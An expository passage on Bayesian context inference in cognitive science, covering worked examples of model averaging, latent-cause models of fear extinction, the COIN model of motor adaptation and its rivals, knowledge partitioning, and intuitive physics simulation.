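For an empty suitcase, the prior times the likelihood is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. For a packed one, it is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. The two products add up to 0.2, the overall probability of seeing a tag. Dividing each by 0.2 gives the *posterior* probabilities, 0.4 for empty and 0.6 for packed. Packed is now the better guess, even though only one suitcase in five is packed.

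The porter can turn these probabilities into a prediction in two ways. With *model averaging*, he weights each model's prediction by its probability and expects 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 10 = 6.8 kg. With *model selection*, he uses only the more probable model and expects 10 kg.

Neither averaging nor selection is always better. Averaging gives 6.8 kg, which is off by 4.8 kg if the suitcase is empty and 3.2 kg if it is packed. Selection is right 60 percent of the time and off by 8 kg otherwise. The average error is 3.84 kg for averaging and 3.2 kg for selection, so selection is better if the porter cares only about the size of the error. But if the harm grows with the square of the error, because a bad misjudgement can injure his back, averaging is better, with an expected harm of about 15 compared with 26 for selection.

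A porter who pulls a suitcase as if it weighed 10 kg may have forgotten that it could be empty, or he may have both possibilities in mind, with the right probabilities, and have chosen the pull that suits him best. An observer could tell which only by giving him more evidence and seeing whether he changes his mind.

An agent can also infer its context from the outcomes of its actions. If a suitcase has lost its tag, a porter can still find out what kind it is by lifting it. In the model described in *Contextual inference through flexible integration of environmental features and behavioural outcomes*, outcomes help an agent distinguish contexts whose surroundings look much the same.

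### Contexts that last

The porter treats each suitcase as a fresh draw, but many contexts last for a while. A *hidden Markov model* accounts for this by including the probabilities that each context will continue or change to each of the others. For example, a driver might be 60 percent sure that the road is icy and believe that the next stretch has a 90 percent chance of being in the same condition. Her prior for ice on the next stretch is then 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58. She updates this prior with what she observes there, then repeats the process for the stretch after that.

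The more often she expects conditions to change, the faster she can switch. If she is certain that this stretch is dry, her prior for ice on the next one is 0.1, and evidence that favours ice by 9 to 1 brings her to even odds. If she thought conditions changed only once in a thousand stretches, she would need evidence of 999 to 1.

In *The effects of probabilistic context inference on motor adaptation*, Cuevas Rivera and Kiebel (2023) simulated this kind of switching with a simplified version of COIN, a model of how people learn movements. Their 50 simulated participants reached for targets while a robotic arm pushed their hands sideways, and after 20 trials the pushing stopped. Participants switched immediately when cues about the context were reliable and more slowly when the cues were unreliable. When their perception of their own hand was noisy as well, some missed the change entirely.

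Other researchers have used hidden Markov models for navigation. *Forward and Backward Inference in Spatial Cognition* describes work that defines a context as a fixed distribution of experiences and uses this definition to explain why some cells in a rat's hippocampus change their firing patterns when the rat's surroundings change.

### When to start a new model

So far we have assumed that the agent knows all the possible contexts in advance. A more realistic agent must also consider that it may be in a new one. The *Chinese restaurant process* is a common way to give this possibility a prior probability. It is named after an imaginary restaurant with unlimited tables, where each new customer tends to sit where many people are already sitting but may also take an empty table. The customers are observations and the tables are contexts.

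Suppose the agent has made t observations and attributed N_k of them to context k. For the next observation, the prior probabilities are

P(known context k) = N_k / (t + α)

P(new context) = α / (t + α)

The number α determines how readily the agent expects new contexts. If α is zero, the agent attributes everything to a single context, while an extremely large α makes it treat nearly every observation as a separate context.

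For example, suppose an agent with α = 1 has attributed six observations to context A and three to context B. The priors for its tenth observation are 0.6 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.1 for a new context. The tenth observation is strange, with a likelihood of 0.01 under A, 0.02 under B and 0.25 under a new context, about which the agent has few expectations. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 0.006, 0.006 and 0.025, so the posterior probability of a new context is about 68 percent. With α = 0.1, it would be about 17 percent, and the agent would probably treat the observation as an oddity within A or B.

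The number of contexts grows slowly under this prior. With α = 1, an agent expects seven or eight contexts in its first 1,000 observations. The formula uses only counts, so a context from this morning gets the same prior probability as an equally common one from last year. To give recent contexts more weight, a modeller has to add something like the driver's transition probabilities.

The formula also never drops a context. *Learning to Represent a Multi-Context Environment* argues that storing a model seems unnecessary if its context is very unlikely to return, and useful if the context is common or part of a repeating pattern. It leaves open whether learners store past contexts in the best way.

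### Why extinguished fears return

Psychologists have used this mathematics to explain a puzzle about fear. If a rat repeatedly hears a tone and then gets a shock, it learns to fear the tone. If it then hears the tone many times without a shock, its fear fades, which psychologists call extinction. In an experiment by Bouton and Bolles in 1979, rats learned the fear in one box and lost it in a second. The tone then frightened them again in the first box and in a third box they had never seen, but not in the second. So extinction had not erased the fear, although older theories with a single association between tone and shock imply that it should.

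*Context, Learning, and Extinction* (Gershman, Blei and Niv, 2010) explains this by supposing that the rat attributes each trial to a hidden, or *latent*, cause that produces everything the rat observes on that trial: the box, the tone, and the shock or its absence. A latent cause is therefore a kind of context. The rat does not know how many causes there are, so it uses the Chinese restaurant process as its prior.

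Their simulation had 20 trials with shocks in the first box, 50 without shocks in the second, and α = 0.1. On the first trial in the second box, the prior favours the old cause by 20 to 0.1, or 200 to 1. But under the old cause, the probability of no shock is only 1/22 and the probability of the second box is only 1/23. These are not zero because the model starts each cause with one imaginary observation of every possible value. A new cause has no other data yet, so the model gives shock and no shock equal probabilities under it, and does the same for the three boxes. The observation is therefore about 44 times more probable under a new cause than under the old one. That is not enough to overcome the prior, and the probability of a new cause is only about 18 percent.

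As the trials without shocks continue, they come to resemble each other more than they resemble the earlier ones. By the fourth, all of them are more likely to share a new cause than the old one. By the tenth, the odds in favor of a new cause are over 200 to 1. The rat now has two local models, and the one that predicts shocks is still intact.

Suppose the rat has attributed all the shock trials to one cause and all the others to a second. Under the model, when it next hears the tone, it assigns a shock a probability of about 91 percent in the first box, 4 percent in the second and 46 percent in the third. The third box matches neither cause, so the rat divides its belief between them. These probabilities agree with the pattern Bouton and Bolles found.

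With α set to zero, the rat would attribute all 70 trials to one cause and put the chance of a shock at about 29 percent in every box. Gershman and colleagues used this setting to represent damage to the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory. Some experimenters had found that rats with such damage no longer recovered their fear in the first box, although earlier studies with different kinds of damage had found that the fear did return. Very young rats also fail to recover the fear if they learn and lose it before about 22 days of age. If they lose it after that age, it returns. The model reproduces this when α is zero before 22 days and 0.1 afterwards.

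Fear can also return because time has passed. The 2010 model cannot explain this, since it has no representation of time. Giving recent causes more weight would help. Suppose a cause's weight is proportional to one divided by the hours since it was last active, and the rat lost its fear a day after learning it. An hour after extinction, the shock cause has a weight of 1/25 and the extinction cause has a weight of 1, so the shock cause's prior probability is about 4 percent. Forty-eight hours after extinction, the weights are 1/72 and 1/48, and the probability has risen to 40 percent. The rat now has much less reason to assume that the safe period is continuing, even though nothing has happened in the meantime.

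A theory without separate contexts can also explain why fear returns after a delay. *The computational nature of memory modification* describes an early account, stimulus sampling theory, in which a tone consists of many small elements that come and go at random. Extinction changes the rat's response only to the elements present at the time. Later, some of the elements that still trigger fear reappear, and the rat is afraid again. The return of fear after a delay is therefore weaker evidence for local models than its return in the original box.

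People treated for a phobia by gradual exposure to what they fear often relapse. *Using computational models of learning to advance cognitive behavioral therapy* applies latent-cause inference to this problem. On this view, a patient who has learned in a clinic that spiders are safe may apply that lesson only there, and still use the old model, which predicts danger, when they see a spider in the cellar.

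### What a higher level adds

In the 2010 model, a rat that meets a new cause has no idea whether to expect a shock, however many causes it has already met. A *hierarchical Bayesian model* adds a level above the local models, where the agent learns what they tend to have in common. The agent can then start a new local model from an informed guess.

*Learning overhypotheses with hierarchical Bayesian models* (Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum, 2007) illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Someone opens 20 bags of marbles and finds that ten contain only black marbles and ten contain only white ones. They then draw one black marble from a new bag. Most people would conclude that the rest of the bag is black too, though one marble is weak evidence by itself.

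Each bag has its own local model, which is the proportion of black marbles in it. The higher level has two numbers. One, b, is the average proportion of black across all the bags. The other, v, is small when each bag tends to have a single colour and large when every bag has about the same mixture. After one black marble, the expected proportion of black in the new bag is

(1 + v × b) / (1 + v)

If v is 1 and b is 0.5, this gives 0.75. A model that cannot learn at the higher level gives this answer because the first 20 bags cannot change its v or b. When Kemp and colleagues let their model learn both, its estimate of v was small, and its estimate for the new bag was 0.99. A v of 0.02, for example, would give this result.

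If the earlier bags had instead contained between 10 and 40 percent black marbles, the model would learn that v is large and b is about 0.25. With v = 10, one black marble would raise the estimate for the new bag only from 25 to 32 percent.

Young children seem to learn in a similar way. Kemp and colleagues set out to explain an experiment in which 17-month-olds spent eight weeks learning invented names for four kinds of object. Each kind had two examples, which shared a shape but differed in colour, texture and size. When the children then learned a name for a new kind of object, they extended it to things of the same shape about 70 percent of the time, so they had learned something about object names in general. The model reproduces this result. It also predicts that children should learn the same thing without hearing names, as long as they can tell which objects belong together. However,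 children in the experiment who heard no names did not extend what they had learned to new kinds. They may not have realised that the objects formed pairs, or the model may be missing something about language.

This makes transfer harder to use as a test for a shared store. A learner with separate local models would also do better in a second context if it had learned what to expect of contexts in general. For example, someone who has opened 20 bags knows that the next one will probably have a single colour, but does not know which. An experimenter would therefore have to identify exactly what transferred.

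### A mixture is still one joint distribution

It is tempting to treat the success of these models as evidence that the mind consists of fragments. After all, the rat has one model in which tones lead to shocks and another in which they do not. But the porter's example shows why this doesn't follow. His priors and likelihoods give a probability for every combination of suitcase and tag:

| | Tag | No tag |
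|---|---|---|
| Empty (2 kg) | 0.08 | 0.72 |
| Packed (10 kg) | 0.12 | 0.08 |

The four numbers add up to one, so they form a joint distribution. The porter's two local models are its rows, and he gets his posterior probabilities from the column for tagged suitcases. His models give different weights without contradicting each other, because one is about empty suitcases and the other about packed ones.

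The same holds for any number of contexts. If an agent has a probability for each context and a local model of what happens in it, multiplying them gives a joint distribution over contexts and observations. Statisticians call this a *mixture*, and engineers use the same idea in neural networks called mixtures of experts. Adding a higher level does not change this. Kemp and colleagues note that a model without the higher level could make the same predictions if it started with the right prior over all the bags together, though that prior would look extremely complicated.

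Gershman and colleagues classify their model as one in which animals try to learn a joint distribution over all the variables they represent, including those unrelated to reward or punishment. Their theory therefore supports a single world model, in the sense of mutually consistent predictions, even though the rat learns separate parameters for each cause. It also suggests that the rat often relies on only part of what it knows, since in the first box it gives almost all the weight to one cause.

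The rat is right to think that the danger depends on the box, but Lewis obviously did not think that the direction of Nassau Street depended on whether he was walking along it or riding the train. A joint distribution could represent that belief, but turning his two maps of Princeton into a mixture would mean wrongly attributing it to him.

Behaviour that changes with context is therefore evidence of incoherence only if the agent would deny that the context matters, or has had every opportunity to learn that it doesn't. The return of fear in the first box meets neither condition. It shows that extinction left the old learning intact, and that the box affects whether the rat uses it.

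### How incoherence can still arise

Exact Bayesian inference over contexts is coherent, but real agents may take shortcuts. One shortcut is to select a model and then forget the alternatives. Suppose the porter's suitcase also has an open zip, as do 90 percent of empty suitcases and 30 percent of packed ones, whether or not they have a tag. If he keeps both possibilities in mind, the tag and the zip together make the suitcase two thirds likely to be empty, whichever he notices first.

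A porter who commits himself after one clue can reach opposite conclusions depending on which clue he sees first. If he sees the tag first, the suitcase is more likely to be packed, so he concludes that it is, and the open zip no longer changes his mind. If he sees the open zip first, the probability that the suitcase is empty is 92 percent, so he concludes that it is empty. He has seen the same evidence in both cases, but he expects the suitcase to weigh 10 kg in the first and 2 kg in the second. No single joint distribution could give both expectations if all he learns is that the suitcase has a tag and an open zip.

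*Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* contrasts the Bayesian models, in which an animal spreads its belief over several contexts, with an earlier model by Redish and colleagues, in which the animal settles on a single context in each trial.

Approximation is another source of incoherence. The number of ways to sort observations into causes grows very fast, so no animal could consider them all. Gershman and colleagues had their simulated animals keep a sample of 3,000 possible sortings and give more weight to those that predicted the observations well. A sample that large gives practically the same results as exact inference, but a random sample of only ten has about a 90 percent chance of missing a possibility whose probability is 1 percent.

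Keeping less likely explanations is useful when later evidence supports one of them. Gershman and colleagues imagine someone who comes home to a flooded house and assumes that it has rained. If they then hear on the news that the day was unusually hot and dry, they may conclude that there was a fire and that the fire engines soaked the house. Someone who had kept only the most likely explanation would have no alternative to return to, and might still believe that it had rained at home while also believing the weather report.

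An agent can also become incoherent if it learns something that applies to both contexts but updates only the model it is using. Suppose the porter had weighed both kinds of suitcase on the same scale, and discovers while lifting packed ones that the scale reads 1 kg too high. If he lowers his estimate for packed suitcases to 9 kg but still expects empty ones to weigh 2 kg, his two models no longer fit with what he knows about the scale. Updating only one model is not always a mistake. In the simulation by Cuevas Rivera and Kiebel, the participants' estimate of the arm's force stopped changing once they were confident that the arm was no longer pushing. This was correct, because a trial without the force contains no information about its strength.

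Exact inference also requires an agent to update several models at once when it is unsure which applies. According to Tabas and colleagues, the COIN model predicts that people use or revise several memories at the same time, which seems to conflict with the usual view in neuroscience that only one is active at a time. They add that researchers don't yet know how the brain infers context.

### Whether such a model can fit anything

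Bayesian inference gives a learner that can always add another context some protection against adding too many, because extra contexts can make the data less probable. Suppose an animal gets a shock on each of ten trials. If all the trials share one cause, and the animal starts with no expectation about how often that cause produces shocks, the probability of this sequence is 1/11. If every trial has its own cause, each shock has a probability of 1/2 and the whole sequence has a probability of 1/1,024. The data are therefore about 93 times more probable under a single cause, even before including the prior's preference for fewer causes. An animal that started a new model for every trial would also never learn anything, because it would always give the next shock a probability of 50 percent.

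But this protects only the animal. A theorist can still choose α, decide which features of the situation the animal notices, and set its initial expectations, all after seeing the results. For example, fear fades more slowly if the tone led to a shock only some of the time. The 2010 model does not reproduce this, but Gershman and colleagues found that it would if they added one more feature that differed between the two phases. They also list three ways their model could produce fear in the third box. Each of these explanations may be correct, but fitting the data this way is weak evidence for the theory.

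Predictions made in advance are better evidence. If a sudden end to the shocks leads an animal to infer a new cause, reducing them gradually might prevent that inference. Each trial would be similar enough to the last for the animal to attribute it to the old cause, and the fear itself would change. The theory was already in print when *Gradual extinction prevents the return of fear* reported a test of this idea. Fear returned after ordinary extinction, both over time and after a shock on its own, but it did not return when the shocks had gradually become rarer. It also returned in a third group that received shocks with increasing frequency during extinction, so the occasional shocks alone cannot explain the difference.

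The result supports the idea that animals start a new model when things change abruptly. It does not show that they do so by Bayesian inference, because in the non-Bayesian model by Redish and colleagues, a new context also becomes more likely when outcomes repeatedly fall short of expectations.

The model by Redish and colleagues did fail elsewhere. An animal that has heard a tone many times without consequences is later slower to learn that the tone leads to a shock, but less so if the shocks come in a different box. This suggests that the animal starts a new model in the new box. In their model, animals are unlikely to do this when they receive more shocks than they expected, so the change of box should have made no difference. Redish and colleagues recognised this problem, and it was one of the reasons for the Bayesian version.

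Kemp and colleagues also made a prediction that they suggested testing with children. If someone can see only 64 marbles, the best way to learn that each bag's marbles are all one colour should be to see two marbles from each of 32 bags. Seeing 32 marbles from each of two bags would teach them a lot about those two bags but little about bags in general. Seeing one marble from each of 64 bags would teach them nothing about whether bags are uniform.

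More recent evidence counts against latent-cause models. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* describes a form of extinction that appears to erase the original memory, and the researchers conclude that latent-cause models do not explain it. Their results agreed better with simulations of ANCCR, a rival model in which animals learn by looking back from an outcome to what came before it. If they are right, some apparent switching between contexts may need a different explanation.

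## Experiments on learning movements and rules

Researchers who study *motor adaptation* disturb people's reaches and record how they compensate, forget and relearn. A person who expects a push to the left will brace against it, and an experimenter can measure how hard, so reaching shows what a learner expects more precisely than fear does. People in these experiments acquire a set of small local models, each of which predicts what will happen to the hand in particular conditions.

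In one version of the task, the participant holds the handle of a robot arm and moves it to a target while the robot pushes the hand sideways. In another, the participant steers a cursor without seeing their hand, and the experimenter makes the cursor move at an angle to the hand's path, for example 30 degrees to one side. People miss at first, but with practice they push back against the robot, or aim to the other side, and hit the target again.

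In *Contextual inference underlies the learning of sensorimotor repertoires*, Heald, Lengyel and Wolpert (2021) used the robot to push the hand sideways, with more force the faster the hand moved. A hand moving at half a metre per second met a force of 7.5 newtons, about the weight of three quarters of a litre of water. On some trials, called *channel trials*, the robot held the hand on a straight path between two stiff virtual walls. This left no error to learn from, but participants still pressed against the wall with whatever force they had prepared. The researchers scored this force, with 0 meaning no compensation for the robot's push and 1 meaning exactly enough to cancel it.

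### Savings and recovery

People usually adapt to a disturbance faster the second time, even after enough undisturbed trials to bring their reaches back to normal. Researchers call this *savings*. In *spontaneous recovery*, a person practises against one push for a long time, then briefly against the opposite push until their compensation is back near zero. During the channel trials that follow, the compensation for the first push temporarily returns without any retraining.

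Neither effect requires separate models for separate contexts. The classic explanation of spontaneous recovery is the dual-rate model, in which a person's compensation is the sum of a fast process that learns and forgets quickly and a slow process that does both slowly. Suppose the slow process contributes 0.6 after long practice and the fast one 0.3. A few opposite pushes might take the fast process to −0.5 but the slow one only to 0.5. The sum is then zero, and the person seems to have unlearned everything. Once the pushes stop, the fast process fades within a few trials and the compensation climbs towards 0.5, then falls as the slow process fades too.

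### How COIN explains them

The COIN model by Heald and colleagues, which an earlier simulation of switching used in simplified form, explains the same effects by context inference. Before each movement, the learner uses the preceding trials and any cue to estimate the probability of each known context and of a new one. It then uses model averaging, weighting each memory's prediction by the probability of its context. If one memory predicts a full push to the left (1), another predicts a full push to the right (−1), and their probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3, the learner prepares a compensation of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

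The movement itself gives more evidence, and the learner revises the probabilities by Bayes' rule. Heald and colleagues call the revised probability of a context its *responsibility*. It determines how much the memory for that context changes. Leaving out gradual forgetting, the rule is

change in memory = responsibility × learning rate × error

If a memory predicted a push of 0.6 and the actual push was 1, the error is 0.4. With a learning rate of 0.5, the memory changes by 0.18 if its context has a responsibility of 0.9, but by only 0.02 if the responsibility is 0.1. When no known context explains the movement, a new context gets a high responsibility and the learner starts a new memory. COIN's prior is related to the Chinese restaurant process, but gives extra probability to the current context continuing.

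People's compensation can therefore improve in two ways. In *proper learning*, they create or change a memory. In *apparent learning*, they change only their estimate of which context they are in. If the learner above became 90 percent sure that the push would go left, the compensation would rise from 0.4 to 0.8 without any change in either memory.

On this account, spontaneous recovery is mostly apparent learning. The learner cannot tell from channel trials which push is active. Because the first push has been by far the more common, the learner soon considers it probable again and uses the memory it has kept for that push.

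### Two predictions

Heald and colleagues tested what they call *evoked recovery* to distinguish this explanation from the dual-rate model. Two groups of eight people made 50 undisturbed reaches, then about 125 against one push, 15 against the opposite push, and finally 150 channel trials. For one group, the robot applied the first push again on the third and fourth of these last 150 trials.

According to COIN, two pushes are strong evidence that the first context has returned, and the channel trials that follow give no evidence that it has ended. The recovery should therefore be large and fade only as fast as the memory itself. In the dual-rate model, two pushes mostly affect the fast process, so the recovery should be brief. Participants showed a strong recovery that lasted until the end of the experiment, nearly 150 trials later.

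The researchers also fitted both models to each person's data, using a measure that penalises extra parameters (COIN has seven and the dual-rate model five). A difference of 4.6 counts as strong evidence for one person. The differences in favour of COIN added up to 302.6 in the spontaneous recovery group and 394.1 in the evoked recovery group. A few people can dominate these totals, so the individual results are more informative. They strongly supported COIN for six of the eight people in each group. The shape of the recovery is even better evidence, because the dual-rate model could not reproduce it even when given more processes with other speeds.

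COIN's other prediction is that a single trial changes every memory, in proportion to how probable each memory's context is. To test this, twenty-four people moved a virtual bar, and the cue was which of two points on the bar they had to bring to its target. During a long training phase, one cue always came with a push in one direction and the other cue with the opposite push. Participants then completed triplets of trials. The first and last were channel trials with cue 1, and the middle one combined either cue with either push. The change in participants' force from the first trial to the last measured what they had learned about context 1 from the middle trial.

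Before training, neither the cue nor the push made a significant difference. After training, people learned most when both belonged to context 1, least when both belonged to context 2, and somewhere in between when the two conflicted. As predicted, the push mattered more than the cue, since participants had also encountered both cues on many trials without any push. The people who responded strongly to the cue were not a separate group from those who responded strongly to the push.

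This result supports graded updating, but the averages would look much the same if people updated only one memory at a time and varied which one. Each person's score for a combination came from only eight triplets. The result is harder to reconcile with a learner who follows only the cue, or with one who changes all memories equally.

### When faster learning is better recall

Heald and colleagues then simulated experiments from other laboratories, using the parameter values fitted to their own 40 participants without adjustment. COIN reproduced savings (faster adaptation the second time). In the simulation, this happened because the learner had met the push before and so considered it more probable, not because the relevant memory learned any faster.

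People who have practised against one push are slow to learn the opposite one, and slower still after more practice. The same reasoning applies here, because the simulated learner has come to expect the first push to continue. People also seem to learn more from one trial when a push usually persists into the next. In the model, this is because they expect the push on the next trial too, and so use more of what they know about it.

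The researchers knew these results when they built the model, so the results are weaker evidence than the two new predictions. They are still more convincing than an ordinary fit, because the researchers did not refit the model. The results also complicate any test of transfer, because someone who learns quickly in a second context may be using knowledge from the first, or may only have found the situation easier to recognise.

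COIN also explains why people return to normal more slowly after a push that built up gradually than after one that began abruptly. As with gradual extinction in rats, a gradual push leads the learner to change the existing memory instead of starting a new one, and the learner then has to change it back.

If COIN is right, people keep several local models for one kind of movement and use them according to context. But a mixture of local models is still coherent, and the results give no sign that participants contradicted themselves. In principle, a COIN learner also consults all its memories of the task before each reach, though most get almost no weight, so within this small domain it is closer to using one model than the word "switching" implies.

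### Context as a set of associations

A simpler theory can also make people's reaches depend on context. In the Rescorla–Wagner model, a classic theory of conditioning, each cue has an associative strength V, which changes after every trial:

new V = old V + α × β × (λ − total V of all cues present)

Here α is how noticeable the cue is, β is a learning rate, and λ is the most associative strength that the outcome can support. The learner adds up the strengths of the cues that are present, without inferring anything about a hidden context.

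Avraham, Taylor and colleagues (2022) tested this theory on reaching in *Contextual effects in sensorimotor adaptation adhere to associative learning rules*. Sixteen people began each reach when they heard a tone or saw a light. After one signal, the cursor always moved 15 degrees to the side of the target, wherever the hand went, and after the other it always moved straight to the target. Participants knew that they could not control the cursor's direction and were told to ignore it and reach straight ahead.

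Participants' reaches still drifted about 15 degrees away from the error over 600 trials. They then made 200 reaches with no cursor, and reached about 1 degree further in the same direction when they got the signal that had come with the error. This effect was small compared with the overall drift, and it was no larger in the seven people who had noticed the connection between signal and error than in the nine who had not. Most of what participants learned with one signal also affected their reaches with the other.

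Earlier experiments had mostly failed to train people to keep two opposite disturbances apart by colour alone. Even after ten days of practice, some interference remained just after a switch. Avraham and colleagues suspected that the colours had come too early. When they presented the tone or light about a second before the signal to move, they found no reliable effect in 64 people. When the cue and the signal came at the same moment, the effect returned in another 64. If they are right, people sort their movements by a predictive cue only if it arrives within a fraction of a second of the feedback or belongs to the movement itself.

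In a final experiment, 22 people trained with the tone and light together. Afterwards, each signal alone had a weaker effect than the pair, and people who responded more to the tone responded less to the light (correlation −0.72). The model implies this because the two signals compete for a limited amount of learning. A theory in which the pair simply labels one stored memory would not, on its own, predict the trade-off.

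Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that the associative model does not explain savings or spontaneous recovery. They liken it to the proper learning in COIN, with the experimenter's signal replacing inference, and suggest combining the two approaches. Their results therefore serve more as evidence that some dependence on context requires no inference about contexts than as a refutation of COIN.

### An estimate of the disturbance

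Engineers have another way to deal with a steady disturbance, which is to estimate its size and subtract it. Sharma, ’t Hart and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling human visuomotor adaptation with a disturbance observer framework*, propose that the brain does this when someone adapts to a rotated cursor. Their model has a quick response to the last error, a "disturbance observer" that estimates the rotation, and a slower system that guides the hand when there is no cursor to follow. The observer's estimate of the compensation a person needs changes on every trial:

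new estimate = F × old estimate + (1 − F) × compensation needed now

Suppose F is 0.9 and the person has fully adapted to a rotation of 45 degrees. After five trials with the opposite rotation, the estimate falls from 45 degrees to about 8. The quick response meanwhile pulls the hand the other way, so the reaches look nearly normal. When the cursor goes back to following the hand, the quick response disappears and the remaining 8 degrees become visible. This is spontaneous recovery without any inferred contexts, and the mechanism is much the same as in the dual-rate model.

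Sharma and colleagues also produced evoked recovery in a simulation but did not compare it with participants' data. The simulated recovery comes from the slower system during 20 trials without a cursor. At the model's usual setting, this system keeps 95 percent of its recent learning from one such trial to the next, so 36 percent would remain after 20 trials and almost nothing after 146. People in the robot experiment still showed recovery after 146 trials. The two tasks differ, and slower forgetting might reduce the discrepancy, but the simulation does not yet account for the robot experiment's result, which gave COIN its best support.

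This model can also produce savings. If the opposite rotation is brief, the observer still has part of its old estimate when the first rotation returns. To match savings after a long period of normal reaching, the modellers either had the simulated person deliberately aim to compensate for half of the rotation, or doubled the quick response to errors. People could plausibly do either, but the model does not explain when they would.

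The model also still uses some local models. To handle two rotations, for instance at two targets, it needs a separate observer for each. It also changes which of its systems guides the hand when the instructions change or the cursor disappears, and the modellers specify when this happens. So the modellers list the contexts in advance instead of having the model infer them. That may be reasonable for a laboratory task in which the experimenter announces each change, but less so for someone who picks up an unfamiliar tool.

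### Where COIN works and where it doesn't

Motor adaptation may involve both kinds of process. Wang, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit sensorimotor adaptation comprises distinct mechanisms for action selection and execution*, separated two forms of learning that persist even when people are told to stop compensating. *Implicit aiming* affects the direction a person chooses, and *implicit recalibration* adjusts how the body carries out the choice. To isolate aiming, the researchers waited until 1.5 seconds after the movement to show the cursor, which nearly eliminates recalibration. To isolate recalibration, they used a cursor that participants could not steer and were told to ignore.

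In one experiment, participants experienced a 30-degree disturbance, returned to normal conditions, and then experienced the disturbance again. They had a quarter of a second to react to each target, which was too short to use a deliberate strategy. The second time, the aiming group learned faster and the recalibration group learned more slowly.

Another experiment included three one-minute breaks. The aiming group's compensation dropped by 6.8 degrees (about 35 percent) after the first break, but by only about 2 degrees after the later ones. The recalibration group's compensation dropped by about 4 degrees after each break.

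Wang and colleagues simulated COIN for the aiming group, treating each break as 15 trials without feedback. During a break, the simulated learner becomes less sure of the context and gives more weight to its memory of normal reaching. As training continues, the disturbed context becomes more familiar than the normal one, so later breaks have less effect. COIN reproduced both the shrinking drops and the savings. It also correctly predicted a larger drop when people had made many normal reaches before the disturbance began.

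A model of the cerebellum that does not use contexts fitted the recalibration group better. In this model, different groups of cells respond to errors in different directions. When people return to normal, the cells for the opposite error become active without cancelling all the earlier learning, and their remaining activity slows relearning. The model did not reproduce the main results for aiming.

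The comparison is incomplete. The researchers could not meaningfully run COIN on the recalibration task, because COIN estimates the disturbance from the relation between the hand and the cursor, and that task has no such relation. They also did not simulate their first two experiments, in which the rotation grew by half a degree per trial up to 70 degrees and then shrank to 25. When participants then tried to reach straight for the target, they were still 10 to 14 degrees off. The current version of COIN attributes a gradual rotation to the outside world and predicts almost no such error. COIN's successes in this study are therefore limited to aiming after an abrupt disturbance.

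The gradual experiments also showed that a few sentences of instruction can change what people take the context to be. The researchers told one group exactly how the rotation would grow and shrink, and told another that people's sense of where their hand is tends to drift when they cannot see it. Both groups compensated equally well during training. After the rotation was gone, the first group's remaining error was 6.4 degrees smaller than that of people who had heard neither explanation, and the second group's was 9.2 degrees larger. The second group had apparently attributed more of the error to their own bodies, and so kept correcting for it.

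### Rules that depend on a label

Participants in reaching experiments never have to say what they believe, and much of what they learn is unconscious. Experiments on *knowledge partitioning* ask for explicit predictions. In *Knowledge Partitioning*, Lewandowsky and Kirsner (2000) asked experienced firefighters to predict how bush fires would spread. Fires tend to go uphill and to follow the wind, so a light downhill wind works against the effect of the slope. In these cases, the firefighters' predictions depended on what kind of fire they thought it was. They tended to expect a fire that crews had to bring under control to follow the wind. If a physically similar fire was a back burn, which firefighters light to starve an approaching fire of fuel, they tended to expect it to go uphill against the wind.

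Since a fire spreads the same way whoever lit it, this comes close to two tests: asking the same question in two contexts, and changing an irrelevant cue. It also involves knowledge that people had acquired over years of work. But firefighters choose when and where to light a back burn, so in their experience the label probably goes with particular weather and terrain. An expert unsure about some condition could sensibly use the label to guess it. The label should stop mattering once the expert knows everything that affects the fire.

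In *Population of Linear Experts*, Kalish, Lewandowsky and Kruschke (2004) found that people learning the relation between two quantities can split a single curve into pieces according to a cue that is irrelevant to the answer. In their model, a person learns a complicated curve as a set of straight lines and uses the cue to choose among them.

For example, suppose the correct answer to an input x is x(10 − x), which rises from 0 to 25 as x goes from 0 to 5 and then falls back to 0 at 10. In training, inputs below 5 always appear in red and inputs above 5 in blue. A learner might remember one line for red, 5x, and another for blue, 50 − 5x. Asked about an input of 8, this learner would answer 10 if it is blue and 40 if it is red, although the correct answer is 16 in either colour.

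The model also predicts how a person's answers vary across repeats of the same question. A learner who averages the two lines, as a COIN learner averages memories, would answer around 25 if both lines seemed equally likely to apply. A learner who selects one line each time would give some answers near 10 and others near 40, with few in between. Kalish and colleagues predicted these separate clusters and reported three experiments that supported the prediction. Averaging may therefore suit the control of a hand, where an intermediate force is a sensible precaution, but may not describe how people apply rules.

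Some learners may not partition, and the number who do can't be inferred from group averages. If half the participants follow the colour completely and the other half ignore it, the average is the same as if everyone followed it halfway. Learners who do partition don't necessarily have incoherent beliefs. In the example, nobody has seen a red 8, so they have had no chance to learn that red and blue inputs obey the same rule.

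These experiments are good evidence that people can keep several local models of a single narrow task, and that what they learn in one context may have little effect in another. They are much weaker evidence that people's knowledge as a whole is divided. Someone who keeps separate memories for two pushes may still have consistent beliefs about robots, and a participant who has just learned an arbitrary curve has had neither time nor reason to connect it with anything else. The firefighters provide the strongest evidence, but even their two rules agree whenever the wind blows uphill, so they could rely on both for years without noticing a conflict. Lewis revised his beliefs about Princeton as soon as he considered them together. An experimenter could test how firmly the firefighters' two rules are separated by showing them their two predictions for the same fire, then asking about a new fire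 some weeks later.

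## Studies of how people explain, predict and plan

Everyday physics is a fairer test of whether people's knowledge is unified than a curve they have just learned in a laboratory. Adults have decades of experience with falling and rolling objects, and the same few laws govern all of them, so a person could in principle use one model for everything from stacking plates to catching a ball.

### One simulator for many judgements

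*Simulation as an engine of physical scene understanding* (Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum, 2013) proposes that people have something close to this, and compares it to a physics engine, the part of a video game that works out how objects move. The proposed "intuitive physics engine" starts from a three-dimensional representation of the scene, uses approximate rules to predict where every object will be a moment later, and repeats this until it has an outcome. Because people can't see exactly where everything is, the engine runs several times from slightly different starting positions and combines the results.

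For example, to judge whether a tower of ten blocks will fall, the model averages the share of blocks that fall across its runs. If five runs end with 10, 8, 0, 9 and 10 fallen blocks, the average is 74 percent.

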